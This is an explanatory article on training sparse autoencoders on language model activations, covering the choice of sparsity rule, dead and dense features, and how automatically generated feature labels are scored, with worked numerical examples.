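# Sparse autoencoders on language model activations: extracting, grouping, checking and using their features

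## What a sparse autoencoder does to a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations, or internal numbers, of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites a long list of these numbers, few of which mean anything on their own, as a short list of active "features" from a large set. Many of these features seem to match something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in computer code. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by analysing its internal computation.

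### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of blocks, or layers. Each block contains an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds an adjustment to the vector rather than overwriting it, so the vector is a running total. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, a view of the architecture that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Anthropic, 2021). After the last block, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

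An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Reading GPT-2's residual stream after every block gives 120 activations for a ten-token sentence. Qwen3-8B, a newer model covered in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), is larger, with 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

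An SAE usually covers a single layer, which the analyst must choose. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used activations from the middle of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract ideas. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used activations from five sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4, where they are rich in content but not yet specialised for predicting the next token.

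### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

One way to interpret an activation is to ask what makes each of its numbers large. This sometimes works inside the MLP, where researchers call the individual numbers neurons, but often it does not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called "polysemantic". It is a poor unit of explanation because knowing that it is active doesn't tell us which of the four unrelated things the text contained. Researchers still dispute how common neurons like this are.

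There is even less reason to expect single numbers in the residual stream to mean something. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that an MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align meaningful properties with single neurons. The residual stream has no such function. One could rotate its whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and the model would behave identically even though every individual number had changed.

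The usual explanation for mixed neurons starts from the idea that a network represents a property of the text as a direction in the space of activations. The stronger the property, the further the activation vector moves along that direction, and the contributions of several properties add up. The classic evidence is that taking the word vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks use this room to store far more properties than they have dimensions, each along its own direction, so a single neuron's activation depends on many properties. Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, a property that is present also registers faintly along the directions of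 others. This interference does little harm if most properties are absent from most texts.

Elhage and colleagues showed this in a small network trained to compress five properties into two numbers and then recover them. When the properties were present all the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each property that is present also registers on its neighbours at about 0.31 of its strength (the cosine of 72 degrees). A nonlinear function at the output can filter out much of that noise.

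This result came from a toy network on synthetic data, and the researchers thought it very unclear how far it carries over to real networks. Neurons can also become mixed without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive properties, each of which is followed by a different next token. The model's average loss (its penalty for poor predictions) is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to only one property and about 0.7 if it responds to two, so mixing lowers the loss even with nothing in superposition. The group had hoped to build models whose neurons were clean from the start, but gave that up because of this argument and their own failed attempts. The alternative was to separate the directions in a finished model.

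### The two equations

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. The familiar kind has a narrow middle layer, which forces it to compress the input. In an SAE, the middle layer has many more units than the input has numbers, but only a few may be active at a time. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain the intuition in *Position* that a collection of texts may span many concepts, but each text contains only a few.

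For an activation x, the SAE computes

z = s(W_enc x + b_enc)

x_hat = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. W_enc is a table of learned weights with one row per feature. Multiplying a row by x gives a raw score for that feature, and b_enc shifts the score up or down. The function s then sets negative scores to zero and, in many versions, small positive ones too. The result, z, has one value per feature, almost all of them zero.

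The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one feature's decoder direction. The reconstruction x_hat is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by the feature's value in z, plus a constant vector, b_dec.

Training adjusts the SAE's weights over millions or billions of activations to bring x_hat close to x, measured by squared distance. A penalty or a hard limit keeps the number of active features low. Without that restriction, an SAE with so many units could just copy its input. The language model stays unchanged, and nobody supplies a list of concepts to look for.

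Suppose that activations had only two numbers, the SAE had four features, and both constants were zero. Let the rows of W_enc be (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1), and let s set negative scores to zero. The calculation for the activation (2.6, 0.8) is as follows.

| Feature | Raw score | Value in z | Decoder direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
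| 2 | 1 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | −0.92 | 0 | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | −0.8 | 0 | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (2.6, 0.8), so two active features out of four rebuild the activation exactly. The encoder needs its own weights because the first two directions overlap. Projecting the activation onto each of them gives 2.6 and 2.2, but the true amounts are 2 and 1. The −0.75 in the encoder's first row subtracts what the second feature would otherwise add to the first.

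A single activation is not enough to determine which features it consists of. The same point, (2.6, 0.8), can also be written as 2.6 times (1, 0) plus 0.8 times (0, 1), or as about 2.7 times a single direction pointing at it. Choosing between these decompositions requires finding what recurs across a great many activations, and even then, finding the sparsest one exactly is, in general, computationally intractable. Bricken and colleagues saw the SAE's simple encoder as an advantage because the language model cannot be solving that problem either, so a more powerful method might recover features that the model cannot use.

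### Width, L0 and explained variance

The width of an SAE is the number of features it has, and its L0 is the average number active at once. In the example, the width is 4 and two features are active. The SAEs for Qwen3-8B have a width of about 64,000 (sixteen features for every number in the activation) and an L0 of 50 or 100.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's average squared error to the average squared error of always guessing the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the mean scores 0. Templeton and colleagues report that their three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token, each explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% that the reconstructions did not reproduce.

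How much a missing part matters depends on how the language model uses it, which explained variance does not measure. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions. With their largest SAE, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older metric, which compares the damage with that from setting the activation to zero. High scores on this metric are easy to get because zeroing the residual stream ruins almost any prediction.

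Good scores on sparsity and reconstruction do not guarantee sensible features. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE of unlimited width could give every activation its own direction. It would have an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction but explain nothing. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in *Gemma Scope 2* that the field has no agreed measure of SAE quality.

### Features and concepts

A feature is a unit of the SAE, consisting of one value in z and one column of W_dec. A concept is a property of text that a person can state in words, such as "mentions a weekday". Peng and colleagues make the same distinction, and call a feature interpretable when its values follow the presence or absence of a single concept.

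The field's vocabulary tends to blur the distinction between an SAE's units and the language model's own features. Elhage and colleagues used "feature" for whatever a language model represents, and considered three definitions without committing to any: an arbitrary function of the input, a property that people can understand, or a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. McDougall and colleagues call an SAE's units "latents", to distinguish them from the features that a language model may or may not contain.

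Even in a favourable case, a feature matches its concept only loosely. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature for Arabic script, which they chose because a computer can check the concept character by character. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose to 98% where the feature was strongly active and fell to 25% where it was barely active, so the label "Arabic script" is mostly wrong for the weakest activations. The feature also stayed at zero on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different feature was active instead. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with a computed score for Arabic script. Most features, such as one that seems to concern fantasy games, can't be checked mechanically in this way.

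Bricken and colleagues left open whether language models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They found a counterpart to the Arabic feature, with a correlation of 0.91, in a second model that differed from the first only in the random seed used to set its starting weights. This suggests the feature is not an accident of one model, though both models were trained on the same text.

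### From small models to public collections

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), first posted in September 2023, showed the method working on small models. A month later Bricken and colleagues did the same, splitting the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into 4,096 features. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. The same year *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same two equations to embeddings, where one vector stands for a whole text, using more than 420,000 abstracts of scientific papers. Since then, public collections have let many researchers use SAEs without training their own. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of Google's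 Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, and Qwen-Scope covers every layer of seven Qwen models. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs.

### The order of the work

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that they often pursue different goals under the same name. An SAE may recover real structure, its features may have accurate descriptions, those features may play a part in the model's own computation, and they may be useful for a practical task. Success at one of these does not imply success at another, which is why an analyst has several separate jobs to do:

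1. Choose a model, a layer and a body of text, and train an SAE on the activations or download one.
2. Name the features, usually by having a language model read the texts on which each is most active, and score how well each name predicts the feature on new text.
3. Group related features into families, with a broad parent and narrower children.
4. Test whether a feature really matches the concept in its name, on near misses as well as on clear examples.
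5. Find out which features affect the output, by setting them to zero or raising them while the model runs.
6. Put the features to use: to steer or train a model, to detect a known concept, to search a collection of texts, or to investigate why a model behaves as it does.

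## Training an autoencoder and extracting its features

Training an SAE requires choosing its training data, a way to keep the number of active features low, and the total number of features. These choices affect which features the SAE learns, so they also matter to someone who downloads a trained one.

### What to train on

SAEs for language models are usually trained on the model's activations. Their features turn on and off from word to word, and changing a feature's value while the model runs can change its output. If an SAE is trained on document embeddings instead, its features describe whole documents. These features can help search a collection, but they don't show how a language model arrives at its next word. The amount of training data also differs. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens, while O'Neill and colleagues had one embedding for each of 425,000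 abstracts.

The analyst also has to choose where in the model to collect activations. An SAE can take the residual stream, or the output of an attention layer or MLP before it is added to the residual stream. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared all three in Qwen3-1.7B by replacing activations with their reconstructions and measuring how much the model's predictions worsened. Replacing attention outputs generally worsened predictions the most. For the residual stream and the MLPs, the first two layers were easy to reconstruct, the next three were much harder, and the later ones gradually became easier again.

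The training text is usually a broad sample of web pages or of the model's pretraining data. An SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for something that rarely appears in this text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) cite an experiment by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained on chats learned features for a chat model's refusals, but SAEs trained on pretraining text did not.

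*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) illustrates typical research settings. Its SAEs have 16,384 or 65,536 features and train on 500 million tokens by default. The training data exclude the start-of-text token and any activation whose norm is more than ten times a reference value.

### Rules for keeping few features active

In early SAEs, the function s was ReLU, which sets only the negative scores to zero. Training minimised

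squared error + λ × (sum of the values in z)

where λ sets the weight of the second term, the L1 penalty. What one really wants to penalise is the number of active features, L0. But that number changes in jumps, so it gives training no gradient, meaning no indication of which way to adjust the weights. The sum changes smoothly and serves as a substitute.

The L1 penalty makes feature values too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature with a true strength of 2, its decoder direction has length 1, and λ is 0.4. A value of 2 gives no error and a penalty of 0.8. A value of 1.8 gives a squared error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.72, for a lower total of 0.76. In this simple case, the best value is λ/2 below the true one. Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage in real SAEs by fixing which features were active and re-optimising only their values. The values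 rose on average in SAEs trained with the L1 penalty but not in those trained with TopK, the group's proposed alternative.

TopK keeps the k largest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. Training then only has to minimise the squared error, and the analyst chooses L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, whether it is a comma or the key word of an argument. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead keeps the k × B largest scores across a batch of B tokens, so some tokens get more features than others.

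JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, leaving scores above it unchanged and setting the rest to zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained such SAEs by penalizing L0 directly. The jump at each threshold provides no useful gradient, so training treats it as a slope within a narrow band, which is 0.001 wide in several later recipes. Only scores inside the band contribute to the threshold's gradient.

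The following example applies the four rules to two tokens and four features. The features have raw scores of 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.8 on token A, and 2.5, 2.2, 1.9 and 0.1 on token B.

| Rule | Values for token A | Values for token B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0 | 2.5, 2.2, 1.9, 0.1 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.2, 1.9, 0 |
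| JumpReLU, thresholds 1, 1.5, 0.3, 0.5 | 3.0, 0, 0.4, 0 | 2.5, 2.2, 1.9, 0 |

Under BatchTopK, a token's feature values depend on the other tokens in the batch. This is inconvenient when using the SAE, so a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule after training, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes. The switch can reduce accuracy. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tested it on transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP's output from its input. The unexplained share of the variance rose from 27.0% with the batch rule to 29.0% with thresholds. The thresholds were too high, especially for rare features.

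No rule has won every comparison. Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave the best reconstructions for a given L0, beating ReLU and performing comparably to the Gated SAE. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) had introduced the Gated SAE in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. It applies the L1 penalty only to the choice of features, not to their values. *Jumping Ahead* then reported that JumpReLU gave better reconstructions than TopK or the Gated SAE on Google's Gemma 2 9B. But JumpReLU is harder to train. In the transcoder experiments of *Cross-Layer TopK*, it left 41.2% of units permanently inactive, against about 3% for the TopK variants, and finding a suitable penalty took repeated runs.

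### Width, L0 and dead features

A wider SAE can hold more features, but it needs more data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed grew roughly as the width to the power of 0.65, so doubling the width took about 57% more tokens. Larger language models also needed wider SAEs to reach the same error. Even a very wide SAE can miss much of a model's knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but *Resurrecting the Salmon* notes that a 34-million-feature SAE had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

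Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value and is not just a trade-off between simpler descriptions and better reconstructions. If L0 is too low, the SAE merges concepts that often occur together, because a mixed feature then reconstructs more of the activation than a pure one would. If L0 is too high, the SAE can learn other solutions that also mix concepts. They propose a measure for finding the right value, which worked in toy models where the correct L0 was known. In language models, it selected the L0 at which small sets of features were best at detecting known concepts. By this standard, most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

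Not all of an SAE's width is usable, because some features may never become active. These "dead" features get no gradient, so ordinary training cannot revive them. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, and found up to 90% dead when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their SAE with 16 million features. One measure was to start each feature with the same encoder and decoder direction. The other was an auxiliary loss, which works as follows:

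1. Compute what the active features failed to reconstruct, e = x − x_hat.
2. Take the dead features with the highest scores and use them to reconstruct e.
3. Add the error of this second reconstruction to the training loss with a small weight, often 1/32.

The dead features now receive a gradient, which moves them towards whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which trained SAEs on embeddings for medical search, the average number of dead features fell from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216 with this loss. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) turned the loss off on Qwen3-8B, and between 61% and 83% of features in a standard SAE died, depending on the layer. But in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test on artificial data, many features remained almost inactive at an L0 of 15 despite the loss.

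Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why some models are so much worse affected than others. A feature's raw score at the start of training is the product of its encoder weights w and the activation x. This product has a constant part and a part that varies with the text:

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation. Suppose one number in the activation is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on that number starts with a score near +10 and is active whatever the text, while one with a weight of −0.01 starts near −10 and is never active.

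The group measures the problem by γ, the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. They derive that in a test on 100,000 activations, the share of features whose score can never rise above zero is about Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is almost zero at γ = 1, about 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15. TopK makes more features dead because it always selects those that align best with the mean. Subtracting the mean activation before training removes the cause. On AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, this cut the share of features dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. Protein and vision models were the worst cases. For every language model in the study, the group could train an SAE with no dead features.

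### Two recipes

O'Neill and colleagues worked with embeddings of paper abstracts rather than the internal token activations of a language model. They used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to turn each of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts into a vector of 1,536 numbers. *Qwen-Scope* applied the same TopK rule to residual-stream activations from seven Qwen models, using the team's in-house pretraining data.

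| | O'Neill and colleagues | *Qwen-Scope* |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One embedding per abstract | One activation per token, at every layer |
| Numbers per input | 1,536 | 2,048 to 5,120 |
| Width | 3,072 to 12,288 | About 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Width ÷ input size | 2 to 8 | 16 or 64 |
| k | 16, 32, 64 or 128 | 50 or 100 |
| Weight of auxiliary loss | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Preparation of inputs | Scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 | Extremely long activations removed |
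| Dead features at the end | None | Negligible in almost all SAEs |

O'Neill and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each field at each setting, and mostly analysed three settings: k = 16 with 3,072 features, k = 32 with 6,144, and k = 64 with 9,216. Each SAE trained for about 13,200 steps on batches of 1,024 abstracts, or about 50 passes through the astrophysics collection and 88 through the smaller one. The astrophysics errors, measured as the share of variance left unexplained, show how k and the number of features affect reconstruction.

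| k | Width 3,072 | Width 6,144 | Width 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.226 | 0.213 | 0.196 |
| 32 | 0.182 | 0.160 | 0.152 |
| 64 | 0.142 | 0.126 | 0.115 |
| 128 | 0.111 | 0.105 | 0.094 |

For a fixed k, the error fell as a power law in the width n:

error = c × n^(−α)

The exponent α ranged from 0.12 to 0.18. For astrophysics with k = 64, the fitted error is 0.46 × n^(−0.15), where n is the SAE's width, so doubling the width cuts the error by about 10%, and halving the error would take an SAE about 100 times as wide. Raising k reduces the error much more. At a width of 3,072, each doubling of k cut the error by 20–22%, while quadrupling the width cut it by only 14–19%. However, a higher k also means more active features for every abstract.

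These fits cover only a fourfold range of widths, so they are a weak basis for predicting how well a much wider SAE would perform. They also use a formula in which the error approaches zero as width increases. Gao and colleagues, who covered a much larger range on GPT-4, got substantially better fits when they included a term for error that remains at any width.

*Qwen-Scope* has two SAEs for each layer of seven models, 544 in all. For the five ordinary models, the two SAEs differ only in k, the number of active features, so a user can see the effect of doubling it. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. For these, the SAE with k = 100 is also four times as wide as the one with k = 50, so a difference between them could come from either change. Six of the models are base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants.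 The seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, is instruction-tuned.

Extracting features from a trained SAE takes no further training. The analyst runs a body of text through the language model and the encoder, and records which features are active on each token and how strongly. An SAE with k = 50 produces at most 50 pairs of feature number and value per token. The analyst then groups these records by feature and ranks them by strength to find the texts on which each feature is most active, and uses those texts to name the feature.

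### Extremely large activations

In many language models, a few of an activation's numbers become enormous at certain tokens, often the first one. These "massive activations" create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations can distort both an SAE and the scores used to judge it. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

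Any SAE that reconstructs this one direction well will have a high explained variance. If w is the share of the variance along it, then

unexplained share overall ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share in all other directions

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.999. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in the other directions, which carry most of the information about the text.

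A dominant direction in the activations also makes the features less reproducible. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, and ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In the most affected models, about 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. This happens because an SAE can rebuild the dominant direction from one feature that points along it, or from many that point partly along it and cancel out elsewhere. TopK limits only the number of active features, so it doesn't determine which of these solutions training reaches, and each seed leads to a different one. Setting one of the features to zero upsets the cancellation and makes the model's predictions much worse, so the feature looks important.

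An L1 penalty favours the single feature, because partly aligned features need larger values to reconstruct the same direction. In the six models where the direction held at least 93% of the variance, between 5.5% and 56% of the top-50 features recurred with TopK, compared with at least 96.5% with ReLU and L1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had the same problem as TopK. Researchers had abandoned the L1 penalty because of shrinkage and had not noticed this benefit. Adding some L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share of features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

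Delisle and Tan recommend removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top features then recurred, and inserting the SAE's reconstructions damaged the model's predictions up to 44% less. Someone with a trained SAE can instead exclude the few features that point partly along this direction from the ranking. Neither step makes the SAE as a whole reproducible. Even after the direction was removed, only 44–68% of all features recurred.

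Simpler precautions work for some models. Leaving out the first token reduced the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The *Qwen-Scope* team removed extremely long activations during training but did not specify a cutoff. When Delisle and Tan tested these SAEs on unfiltered text, the unexplained share of the variance outside the dominant direction was typically about 99 times the overall unexplained share. After they dropped the longest 0.8% of activations, the two were nearly equal. Users of these SAEs should apply a similar filter before relying on any score.

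### Features that are active too often

Most features are active on a tiny share of tokens, but some, called "dense" features, are active on 10–50% of them. Dense features rarely have an obvious meaning, and many researchers suspected they were by-products of training. Gemma Scope 2 trained its SAEs with an extra penalty to prevent dense features.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this suspicion on Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of an SAE's dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared again. This suggests that dense features reflect something present in the model's activations most of the time.

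Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A feature's value cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues identified several such quantities, including a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, the model's uncertainty about the next token, and the next token's first letter. Some pairs appear to have no fixed meaning. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. A single label for such a feature would be wrong in most contexts. The group could explain fewer than half of the dense features and think some of the rest may be noisy mixtures.

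### Capacity spent on generic patterns

An SAE lowers its average error most by learning common patterns. In general text, many of these are of little interest to a specialist. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby therefore trained JumpReLU SAEs only on medical text, using 195,000 questions and answers (about 50 million tokens). They used activations from layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models and compared their SAEs with Gemma Scope, Google's earlier collection of SAEs trained on general text.

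At the same L0, the medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance. They had features for taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis and hair cells in the ear, while a Gemma Scope SAE had features for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of the verb "get". Labels predicted both kinds of feature well, with F1 scores (1 is perfect) of 0.94 for taste sensations and 0.98 for "often", so a high label score doesn't show that a feature is useful to a doctor.

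The group also examined what the SAEs failed to reconstruct. If a linear formula can predict an SAE's error from the activation, the SAE has probably missed features that it could have represented. The medical SAEs' errors were smaller and harder to predict this way, which suggests that they had missed fewer. The group concludes that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features that a specialised field requires. The evidence is too narrow to support this, because about 94% of the examples came from a single collection of medical entrance-exam questions, and clinical notes or research papers may well require other features.

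## Naming features and scoring the names

The features of a newly trained SAE are identified only by number, and there are usually too many for people to name by hand. Researchers therefore use automatic interpretation, in which one language model writes a label for each feature and another tests the label. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023, using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2.

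### Labelling features of scientific abstracts

O'Neill and colleagues labelled the features of their SAEs on paper abstracts as follows:

1. For each feature, they collected the five abstracts that activated it most, plus randomly chosen abstracts that did not activate it.
2. They gave both sets to GPT-4o. The prompt told it to list what the active abstracts had in common, rule out anything that also appeared in the inactive ones, and state the simplest remaining explanation in one to eight words.
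3. They gave the label to a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, with one abstract at a time. Three of these abstracts activated the feature and three did not, all chosen at random. For each, the model gave a confidence from −1 (certainly inactive) to +1 (certainly active).
4. They computed the correlation between the six confidences and the truth, with +1 for active and −1 for inactive. They also computed an F1 score, counting any confidence above 0 as a prediction of "active".

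Some labels name a topic, such as "Cosmic Microwave Background", while others describe a paper's stance, such as "Critique or refutation of theories". The abstracts that most strongly activated the second feature included that of "What if string theory has no de Sitter vacua?"

The median correlation was between 0.65 and 0.71 for the machine learning SAEs and between 0.85 and 0.98 for the astrophysics SAEs. It was higher in SAEs with fewer features and a smaller k. The group thinks this is probably because these SAEs learn coarser features, which are easier to identify. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a similar pattern inside nested SAEs, whose innermost features must reconstruct the activation by themselves and so tend to be broader. Label scores averaged 0.74 for the innermost features and 0.57 for the outermost. However, coarser SAEs reconstruct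 their input less accurately.

The score also depends on the model that makes the predictions. In a trial on 50 features, O'Neill and colleagues found that correlations were much lower, and F1 only moderately lower, when GPT-3.5 Turbo made the predictions, whether GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo had written the labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely gave confident answers, which lowers the correlation but leaves F1 unchanged as long as each answer has the correct sign. Scores from studies that used different models to make the predictions are therefore not directly comparable.

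### How much six abstracts can establish

Suppose the predicting model gives confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.2 for the three active abstracts, and −0.9, −0.7 and 0.1 for the three inactive ones. These confidences average zero. Multiplying each by the truth and adding up gives 3.0, and the squared confidences add up to 2.8, so

correlation = 3.0 / √(2.8 × 6) ≈ 0.73

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "active" predictions that are right) and recall (the share of active abstracts that the model finds). Three confidences are above zero, and two of these belong to active abstracts, so precision is 2/3. There are three active abstracts in total, so recall is also 2/3, and F1 is 0.67. Changing a single answer has the following effects.

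| Changed answer | Correlation | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Active abstract, from −0.2 to 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Active abstract, from 0.8 to −0.8 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Inactive abstract, from 0.1 to −0.1 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

A single answer can therefore change the same label's score from excellent to poor. In the last row, even a small change in an almost undecided answer moves F1 by 0.13.

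With three active and three inactive abstracts, F1 can take only 11 different values. For their later analysis of feature families, O'Neill and colleagues kept features with an F1 and a correlation of at least 0.8. The F1 cutoff allows one mistake in six abstracts. Coin flips would meet it about 11% of the time, a label that is right on 70% of abstracts about 42% of the time, and a label that is right on 90% about 89% of the time. Even six right answers out of six are compatible, at the 95% level, with a label that is right on only 61% of abstracts.

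Six abstracts are enough to reject most useless labels, but not to rank two reasonable ones. Averages and medians over many features are much steadier than scores for single features, because the individual errors largely cancel out. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one SAE five times and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004.

### Detection and fuzzing

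The original way to score a label was simulation. A model reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature will be active on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. This is expensive, so researchers usually tested only a few texts per feature. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed cheaper tests that treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier:

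- In detection, the judging model reads the label and several snippets of text, and decides which snippets activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, some words in each snippet are marked, and the model decides whether the marked words are the ones on which the feature is active.

The group also tried a method that treats the label as a search query and checks whether an embedding model ranks the active snippets above the inactive ones. To compare the methods, they had people rate how well 81 labels fitted the texts. The costs below are for scoring 100,000 features on 100 snippets each, using Llama 3.1 70B for every method except the embedding one.

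| Method | Cost | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

In their main experiments, Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 active and 100 inactive snippets. For a score of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.03, compared with about 0.18 for six texts. The median label for an SAE on Gemma 2 9B scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, where guessing gives about 0.5. Labels that people wrote for 100 features did no better, with medians of 0.75 and 0.74. This suggests that most of the remaining errors come from features that are hard to describe, or from the judging model.

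Fuzzing and detection catch different faults, so both are worth running. One label, which described verbs that "link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The judging model recognised the right words once they were marked, such as "is" in "this is technically correct syntax". But the label didn't describe the contexts in which the feature was active, so the model could not pick out the right snippets.

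### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

The texts that activate a feature most strongly often don't represent the full range of texts that activate it. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest examples were all about buffers. A label based only on these examples described things that separate or protect, and it scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When the labelling model was given examples from the whole range of activations, it added "buff" and the television character Buffy to the label, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93.

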